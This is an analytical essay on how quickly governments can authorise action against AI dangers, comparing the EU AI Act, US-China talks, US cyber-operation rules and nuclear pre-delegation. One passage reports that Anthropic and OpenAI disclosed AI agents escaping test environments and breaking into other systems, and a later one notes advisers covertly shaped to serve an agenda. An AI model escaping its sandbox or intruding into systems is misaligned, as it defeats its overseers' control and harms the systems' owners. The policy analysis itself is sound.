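The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The draft contained almost nothing about general-purpose models, because ChatGPT would not be released for another 19 months. Lawmakers had to add rules for such models during negotiations. France, Germany and Italy still opposed making those rules binding in November 2023, and negotiators reached a deal that December.

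The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply a year later. On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce them. It can now evaluate a model, restrict its sale in the EU and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

This took five years and three months. About half of that came after the December 2023 deal, because legislators wanted to give companies time to adapt and regulators time to hire staff. A faster parliament would have shortened only the time before the deal.

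The Commission can use its powers against foreign companies that sell in Europe. On 4 December 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and broke into other systems. Some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers such tests, so the Commission may first have to defend its authority. Even if it wins, it could keep the companies' models off the European market but couldn't shut down computers in California.

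### Talks between the United States and China

Agreements between rival states have been even slower, relative to how little they contain. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to start government talks on AI, and their officials first met six months later, in Geneva. In November 2024, a year after agreeing to the talks, the two presidents agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither side had much reason to oppose this principle, and the agreement included no way to check that the other side complied.

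Donald Trump's government resumed the effort in 2026. After a summit in September, the United States announced a regular AI dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents. When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some joint guardrails but gave no details. In its account, China said only that AI should always stay under human control. Bessent described an agreement that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI, but neither government put it in a written statement.

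An incident channel doesn't commit either country to stop anything, but it could still save time in a crisis, because one government could ask the other what has happened instead of waiting for its own intelligence agencies to find out.

### Sorting the cases

| Measure | Target | Kind of act | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Domestic company | Order | 1 day from Amazon's warning |
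| Lifting of the ban | Domestic company | Order | 18 days |
| Limits on GPT-5.6 | Domestic company | Informal request | 13 days from limited to public release |
| US executive order and testing framework | Mostly domestic companies | Voluntary rule | 8 weeks, then about 2 months |
| EU AI Act | Domestic and foreign companies | Binding rule | 5 years and 3 months to enforcement |
| US-Chinese statement on nuclear weapons | Rival state | Agreement | 1 year |

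Speed depends on the kind of act. The same administration, dealing with the same company over the same family of models, took a day for an order but four months for a voluntary framework. An order applies to one case and a single official can sign it, whereas a rule has to suit cases that nobody has seen yet, and everyone it would affect has a reason to argue about the wording.

The only order in the table is against a domestic company, so it is harder to tell how much the target matters. The ban on Fable 5 is also a single, unusual case. The administration had been feuding with Anthropic for months over military uses of its models, and had tried to bar it from defence contracts. Officials might have given more than 90 minutes to a company they trusted, as they apparently did with OpenAI.

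### Exercises

Officials have also practised for AI emergencies. In June 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held a four-hour exercise in which more than 50 specialists from governments and companies worked through a security incident involving an AI system. CISA published the resulting playbook seven months later.

RAND has run exercises in which players act as cabinet secretaries on the Principals Committee. In one, they have to respond to a large cyberattack without knowing whether a foreign state, a terrorist group or an AI acting on its own carried it out. The response players wanted depended heavily on who they thought was responsible. In a separate game, *Intelligence Rising*, players run governments and AI companies through several years of competition. Its organisers drew on 43 games in a 2024 paper and found that good outcomes nearly always required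 cooperation between players who had strong reasons to compete.

These exercises are a poor guide to how long real decisions would take, because the organisers decide when a session or turn ends, and the players don't have to clear papers with lawyers or wait for a parliament. The RAND exercise still gives a useful hint about which steps would take time. Its players could hardly choose a response until they knew whom they were dealing with. That step wasn't needed in June 2026, when it was already clear who ran Fable 5.

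### Why a foreign rival is a different problem

The June order shows that the US government can act on an AI danger within a day if one official has the power to sign and the target obeys. The Commerce Department only had to send a letter, and Anthropic's staff switched off the models under threat of prosecution. An order would work as quickly on another American company but not on a Chinese one, mainly because it relies on the company to carry it out. A Chinese developer could ignore the letter, so the United States would have to stop it by force, sabotage or cutting off its supplies.

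Washington would also be slower to recognize a Chinese advance. Amazon could test Fable 5 as soon as it came out, and its chief executive could reach the Treasury secretary by phone the same day. Washington has no similar source among the investors in Chinese laboratories. It can test models that Chinese companies release, but for unreleased ones it would depend on intelligence, which would be uncertain, as it was in Cuba and Iraq.

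The American restrictions, the quickest action any government has taken on AI, held back the leading country's own developer and may have helped its rivals. Law Gazette's *US government's clashes with AI pioneers over national security* cites reports that the restrictions were encouraging people to use Chinese systems such as Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2. Even Chinese developers can't withdraw their open-weight models, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

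A bombing is also harder to reverse than a shutdown. Anthropic turned Fable 5 back on when the government decided it was safe enough after all. A president who bombed a Chinese data centre on evidence as weak as Amazon's report couldn't undo the strike 18 days later, and might be at war with a nuclear power. He would have good reason to take longer to decide, even though the law might let him give the order just as fast.

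The closest example of a quick order against a foreign AI rival is the use of "is informed" letters to stop chip sales to China, which Rozenshtein mentions. On 26 August 2022 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its best AI chips there, with immediate effect. Nvidia complied, then designed slightly weaker chips that the rules didn't cover. The government didn't restrict those until October 2023, nearly 14 months after the letter. In the meantime Chinese companies bought large numbers of them, and DeepSeek used about 2,000 to train the model behind the chatbot that made it famous in January 2025.

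## Can authorization be made faster, and what is lost?

The US government could make Nvidia stop its chip sales at once in August 2022 because Congress had given it power over exports long before. Governments can also authorize the use of force in advance through *pre-delegation*, which permits a subordinate to act when stated conditions are met. This can cut authorization time almost to zero. Contingency plans mostly save deliberation and execution time, and AI advisers might speed up recognition and deliberation. But saving time in these ways also leaves less time for someone to notice a mistake.

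### Cyber operations before and after 2018

American rules on hacking foreign computers make a useful comparison, because successive presidents changed who had to approve an operation.

In 2012 President Obama issued Presidential Policy Directive 20 (PPD-20), which required several departments, including Defense and State, to agree before an offensive cyber operation. The directive is still officially secret, but Edward Snowden leaked it and the text is available online (Lin 2022, *President Biden's Policy Changes for Offensive Cyber Operations*). A proposal had to pass every level of the interagency process, and Alexus Grynkewich, a general on the Joint Staff, said anyone could stop it at any point.

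Gary Corn, a former chief lawyer at Cyber Command, writes in *National Security Decision-Making in the Age of Technology* that deliberations over military cyber operations took months to years before 2018. Part of the delay came from a legal argument. Covert action is the CIA's job by long-standing policy, so other departments could object that a secret military cyber operation counted as covert action. Congress settled the question in 2018 by defining such operations as traditional military activities, and complained that the executive branch had "squandered years" on it.

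The same year, President Trump replaced PPD-20 with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13). It is also secret, but the Pentagon's top lawyer has said that it allows the president to delegate "well-defined authorities" to the defense secretary for time-sensitive operations. The Pentagon then consults the other departments itself, without going through the National Security Council's committees. The president still makes some decisions. Engadget (2018) reported that the new policy covered actions below the "use of force" and was nearly identical to a plan the Obama administration proposed in 2016.

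Nobody has published figures on how long approvals took before or after the change. Corn reports that Cyber Command's chief, General Paul Nakasone, acknowledged dozens of operations against foreign hacking and propaganda in the first few years. Defense Daily's *Cyber Command Increasing Operations, Acting Commander Says* gives more than 6,000 successful operations in 2024, an increase from the year before. The two numbers aren't comparable, since the second may include defensive work. Neither measures how quickly operations were approved.

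Approval may no longer be the main obstacle. Katie Sutton said in September 2026 that the Pentagon receives far more requests for cyber operations than its forces can carry out (Otto, 2026, *Pentagon cyber chief*). If an approved operation has to wait for a free team, the delay has moved from authorization to execution.

### The review under Biden

In early 2022 the Biden administration began to review NSPM-13. Current and former officials debated it in CyberScoop's *Biden administration is studying whether to scale back Trump-era cyber authorities*. Michael Daniel, Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, conceded that decisions had sometimes been slow, but said that an ally's greater speed didn't prove the ally was right. Christopher Painter, formerly the State Department's top cyber official, thought the Pentagon had caused some of the delays itself. He accepted that the government must respond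 at once to an attack in progress, but thought it often has time to plan, and that in those cases the White House should combine cyber operations with diplomacy and sanctions.

The departments disagreed most about third countries. To disable a Russian server, Cyber Command may have to enter a computer in a country outside the dispute, and the State Department wanted more say over whether to tell that country first. CyberScoop's *State to gain more ability to monitor DOD cyber ops* reported an agreement that would give the State Department more influence, though Biden hadn't yet signed it. According to Lin, the Pentagon had been able to override the State Department's objections without explanation and without the White House knowing. Under the change, the Pentagon would have to tell both why it was going ahead.

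Requiring an explanation takes less time than requiring consent. Corn told CyberScoop that he did not object in principle to notifying third countries, but that sending individual cases back to the National Security Council would defeat the purpose of delegation. Other supporters of NSPM-13 opposed almost any change. In a letter reproduced in WisPolitics' *Cyberspace solarium co-chairs urge President Biden to maintain cyberdeterrence posture* (2022), Senator Angus King and Representative Mike Gallagher cited reports that the 2018 rules had helped limit Russian interference in the 2018 and 2020 elections. One official who had feared the 2018 change later said that none of the horrible things people expected had happened.

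### Private companies join in

On 12 August 2026 Trump set up a programme that lets approved American companies, under government supervision, break into foreign criminal groups' computers to spy on them or disable them (White House, *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime*, 2026). An official from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security must both approve every operation in writing. They can't approve operations likely to kill or seriously injure people, or to count as a use of force under international law.

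The programme must also check that its operations won't disrupt those of the police, the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies or other departments. These checks stop a company from ruining a government operation, but, as Nick Leiserson objected in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Inside the Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), they use up the time that hiring companies was supposed to save. The memorandum allowed 60 days for writing the procedures, and DiMolfetta (2026), in *New FBI cyber strategy seeks faster action against hackers, larger industry role*, found that the Justice Department was still working on the rules in September.

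| Rule | Who approves an operation | Limits | Evidence on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPD-20 (2012) | Several departments, by consensus | None on the size of an operation, if all agreed | Months to years, according to Corn |
| NSPM-13 (2018) | Defense secretary | Reportedly below the use of force | Dozens of operations in the first few years |
| Proposed revision (2022) | Defense secretary, who must explain the decision to the State Department and the White House | Apparently unchanged | None published |
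| Memorandum on private firms (2026) | Two officials, in writing | Criminal groups only, and no use of force | None published |

An attack that disabled a leading Chinese AI project would probably not fit any of the delegated powers in the table. The 2026 programme excludes foreign governments, and the damage might well count as a use of force. Lin argues that cyber operations with strategic effects, such as interfering with an adversary's control of its nuclear weapons, should need the president's approval.

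### Nuclear weapons

President Eisenhower delegated much more than this. He feared that a Soviet attack might kill him or cut his communications before he could authorize a response. By the end of 1959 he had approved instructions that let senior commanders use nuclear weapons if the United States or its forces came under attack and there was no time to reach him. One of these permissions, which Lin mentions, allowed the commander of North American air defence to use nuclear weapons against attacking Soviet bombers.

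In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy warned President Kennedy that a commander who faced a large Soviet attack and couldn't reach him might start a nuclear war on his own. The instructions to commanders stayed in force after the warning. If the president was dead or missing, they called for a full nuclear attack on both the Soviet Union and China, even if only one of them had attacked. That order stood for nine years, until President Johnson changed it in 1968. Its drafters could only imagine the situation it was meant for, and nobody was required to reconsider it.

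Today only the president can order the use of U.S. nuclear weapons, and Lin writes that most people consider delegating that power a bad idea. The president doesn't need anyone's consent, so authorization adds no delay. But a missile from Russia would arrive in about 30 minutes, and one from a submarine near the coast in perhaps half that. Satellites and radars need several minutes to detect an attack, and officers need more to assess it and reach the president. Land-based missiles need a few minutes to launch after he gives the order. By common estimates, he has six to twelve minutes to decide.

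A president faces the deadline only if he wants to launch the land-based missiles before they are destroyed. American submarines at sea would survive, so he could wait to see whether the warheads land and still retaliate. Building those submarines gave presidents more time to think than any change in procedure could have. A government worried about a rival's AI could also try to gain time by making its own computers, power grid and armed forces harder to disable, though defence may not be possible against every AI-designed weapon.

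### Plans and triggers

A contingency plan saves time because officials have already worked out the options and the armed forces know what to do, but it doesn't give anybody permission to act. Trump's quick decision to bomb Fordow in 2025 relied on such planning.

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, want governments to prepare for AI emergencies without yet deciding how to regulate AI. (Bullock is the lawyer who doubted the legal basis of the June order against Anthropic.) They assume that AI could transform society within ten years and that nobody can predict which dangers it will bring. Hiring experts and setting up secure ways to share information take years, so they argue that a government that starts only when the danger is unmistakable will probably be too late to respond in a measured way.

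Winter and Bullock propose that AI companies report their safety tests to the government, that the law protect employees who warn of serious risks, and that government laboratories test the most advanced models. They also suggest a "reserve corps" of industry experts who could advise officials in an emergency. The first three measures would mainly shorten recognition time, and the reserve corps would shorten deliberation. Winter and Bullock would spend almost without limit on such measures. They argue that if AI may matter as much as the Industrial Revolution, a 5% chance that a measure helps is enough to justify its cost.

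They also favour "if-then" rules, which take effect only when a stated condition is met. A government that has already agreed on its response to a dangerous event doesn't have to debate it on the day. But the condition is hard to choose. SB 1047, a bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the model behind its R1 system, so the threshold would soon have missed important models. Winter and Bullock would let an agency update such definitions rather than wait for Congress, which passed only 27 laws in 2023.

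Someone also has to decide whether the condition has been met. METR and Anthropic disagreed about whether Anthropic's early warning threshold had been met. Two governments would have more to lose from admitting that a threshold had been crossed, and less access to the evidence. A trigger can therefore make it faster to decide on a response but slower to establish that the condition has been met, because people who oppose the response will dispute the facts instead.

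### AI advisers

AI systems could read incoming intelligence, compare a proposal with existing law, find contradictions between departments' papers and draft compromises. Much of the interagency process is this kind of work, so AI could save a lot of time. But *The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob 2025), a Forethought paper, argues that the US government is adopting AI too slowly to benefit.

She reports that private-sector job advertisements are four times as likely as public-sector ones to involve AI. The Defense Department accounts for 70 to 90% of federal AI contracts, so the civilian departments, whose lawyers and diplomats also have to clear papers, are further behind. She blames government's slow adoption of AI on a shortage of technical staff, slow purchasing, old computer systems and rules that give officials little reward for trying anything new. Civilian agencies reported more than twice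 as many AI uses in 2024 as in 2023, but she expects the gap between government and companies to widen, especially if AI progress accelerates.

She also worries that a government that delays may later adopt AI in a rush. In a crisis, officials might install powerful systems without testing them or understanding their weaknesses. She suggests preparing teams of AI experts who could join the government at short notice, and choosing a few safeguards simple enough to maintain in a crisis.

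The Pentagon has since tried to move faster. According to Enow's *The 30-Day problem*, a January 2026 directive requires it to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release. That is quick by government standards, but officials could still get the models a month after the AI companies' customers, and later still than the companies' own staff.

AI advice would pose a particular problem for a government deciding whether to act against the leader's rivals, because the best available adviser might well be the leader's own product. Vaintrob warns that officials could come to rely on systems that someone has shaped, in ways that are hard to detect, to serve a particular agenda. Checking for that would take time. Even unbiased advice can't replace a vote in Congress or the Dutch government's agreement, so AI would do least to speed up approvals that depend on someone else's consent.

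### A false alarm

Robert Gates, the former CIA director, writes in his memoirs that William Odom, the military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, woke Brzezinski with a phone call in the middle of the night to say that 220 Soviet missiles were heading for the United States. Brzezinski knew that Carter would have only three to seven minutes to order retaliation, but he decided to wait for Odom to get confirmation before calling the president. Odom called back and said the number was 2,200. Just before Brzezinski was going to call Carter, Odom called a third time to report that the other warning systems showed no launches.

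Gates blames a training tape loaded into the warning computers, which did happen in November 1979. But the hour of the calls fits better with a false alarm in June 1980, caused by a failed computer chip. Either way, waiting a few minutes helped because readings from a second, independent set of sensors would soon confirm or refute the warning.

The value of a second source depends on how rare real threats are. Suppose an intelligence agency checks whether a rival's AI has become dangerous, and there is a 1% chance that it has. The check detects a real danger 90% of the time and raises a false alarm 2% of the time when there is no danger (all figures are invented). An alarm multiplies the odds of danger by 0.9/0.02, or 45, raising them from 1:99 to 45:99. That is a probability of about 31%, so the alarm is still more likely to be false than true.

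If a second, independent check with the same error rates also raises an alarm, the odds that the danger is real rise to 2,025:99, a probability of about 95%. Acting on the first alarm alone would be right only if failing to stop a real danger was at least 2.2 times as bad as attacking a harmless project. After two alarms, acting could be justified even if failing to stop the danger was only a twentieth as bad. Waiting a month for the second check would be well worth it if the window was 300 days, but impossible if it was ten.

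The two checks must be independent for this to work. If both rely on the same informant or the same benchmark, the second adds very little.

### Does haste make people judge worse?

Experiments on time pressure give mixed results. In *Does Time Pressure Have a Negative Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy?*, ALQahtani, Rotgans and colleagues (2016) asked 42 doctors in specialist training to diagnose eight written cases. After each case, they told 23 of the doctors that they were behind schedule. Those doctors averaged 96 seconds per case and scored 0.33 for accuracy on a scale from zero to one, while the others averaged 152 seconds and scored 0.51. The difference in accuracy amounts to 37% more errors under time pressure.

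But Norman and colleagues (2014), in *The Etiology of Diagnostic Errors*, found almost no difference in accuracy when they asked some of 204 trainee doctors to be quick and the others to be careful and thorough. The quick group spent 69 seconds per case and diagnosed 44.5% correctly, while the careful group spent 89 seconds and diagnosed 45% correctly. Perhaps feeling late harms accuracy more than having less time does, or perhaps 20 seconds was too small a difference to matter.

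Other researchers studied whether haste makes people less cooperative, which would matter in a dispute between rivals. In a 2012 experiment by Rand, Greene and Nowak, people who had to decide within ten seconds gave more money to a shared fund than people who had to wait at least ten seconds. Twenty-one laboratories later repeated the experiment. Among people who obeyed the time limits, the hurried group again gave more, by about ten percentage points. But two-thirds of the hurried group had missed the deadline, and when the researchers counted everyone, the hurried group gave slightly less, by under half a percentage point. Generous people may decide faster, in which case excluding those who missed the deadline would make haste look like the cause of their generosity.

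Comparisons of historical decisions can go wrong in the same way. Leaders tend to decide quickly when the right answer seems obvious, as after September 11, and slowly when it doesn't. A list of quick successes therefore tells us little about what would happen if leaders had to make a hard decision quickly. Robert Kennedy's claim that a decision within 24 hours would have been riskier in October 1962 is more relevant, but it concerns a single case. The experiments tested people working alone for a minute or two, and no study has randomly assigned cabinets to take either a day or a month to decide about war.

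### Oversight, escalation and abuse

Faster approval usually means that fewer people know about a decision beforehand. MeriTalk reports that the Trump administration took more than 17 months to give Congress the documents on NSPM-13, its rules for approving cyber operations, and did so only after Congress required it by law. Representative Jim Langevin said that reading them made him more confident in the safeguards. The delay is hard to defend, since disclosure slowed no operation and reassured a critic. The law now also requires a yearly report on cyber operations, which lets Congress catch problems afterwards without delaying the operations.

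The danger of escalation depends on the size of the operation. Borghard and Lonergan, in *What Do the Trump Administration's Changes to PPD-20 Mean*, argued in 2018 that people were too worried about escalation. A cyber weapon often works against only one target, and the attacker has to gain access to that target in advance, so an attacked country may have no suitable weapon ready for a quick reply. They also thought clear standing rules of engagement could control the remaining risk. Their argument is reasonable for attacks on a propaganda office's servers, but much less reassuring for an attack on a project that a nuclear power considers vital, because that country could answer with missiles.

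The 2026 programme adds a risk of hitting the wrong target. Officials must assume that a foreign hacking group is independent of its government unless they have clear intelligence that it isn't. Some groups switch between working for criminals and working for a state, so an American company could attack part of a foreign government even while following the rules.

Officials can also use standing powers for purposes that nobody intended. CyberScoop cites a report that NSPM-13 figured in a draft order, which Trump never issued, for the defense secretary to seize voting machines after Trump lost the 2020 election. In its June 2026 order, the Commerce Department used a tool made for exports to switch off an American company's models for Americans as well. Because of this risk, Winter and Bullock decided not to recommend broader emergency powers, even though a real emergency might require them.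 They cite the government's dispute with Anthropic over military uses of AI, in which the government appeared to use powers meant for foreign adversaries to punish the company for its position in contract talks.

They also consider the objection that better-prepared regulators will find reasons to regulate. They answer that gathering information and hiring experts gives the government little power to abuse. This seems mostly right, and the June order supports it. The government already had the power to act within a day, but other experts thought it had misjudged the report it acted on.

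### Delay is also a decision

Corn argues that people who count the risks of acting often forget the risks of waiting. Failing to decide is itself a decision, he writes, and nobody takes responsibility for it. Under PPD-20, a department could block an operation by never agreeing to it. He considers this a design flaw, because the official accountable for the outcome had lost control of the choice. Doing nothing is sometimes best, but someone should choose it deliberately.

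His point about responsibility is strong and applies well beyond cyber operations, but his evidence that delay did harm is weaker. He says American restraint before 2018 encouraged foreign hackers, but the major attacks he mentions, on SolarWinds, Microsoft Exchange and the Colonial fuel pipeline, took place or came to light in 2020 and 2021, when the faster rules were already in force. Quick approval may still have prevented other attacks that the public never heard about.

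Enow accepts that an authoritarian government can order officials to use an AI system without a debate, but argues that open criticism and slow procedure catch errors that a rushed launch would miss. Her example is China's Covid apps, whose false positives trapped people in lockdown with no good way to appeal. That case doesn't show that a slower government would have done better overall in the pandemic. The EU's AI Act is a better example, because if the European Parliament had passed the 2021 draft within a year, the law would have had almost no rules for general-purpose models.

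The AI Act's long delay helped because lawmakers learned something important while they waited. Officials apparently learned much less during PPD-20's delays, since they were arguing about which department had the right to act.

Daniel suggests that the more destructive an operation is, and the more it offends other countries or sets an example for them, the more senior the officials who review it should be. By that standard, a small operation against a server could go ahead on a delegated order, while an attack on a foreign AI project would go to the president and probably to allies. A government would have the most reason to hurry in deciding on such an attack, but pre-delegation would save the least time there. Even Solana, who already had the NATO allies' permission to bomb Yugoslavia, consulted them again before using it.
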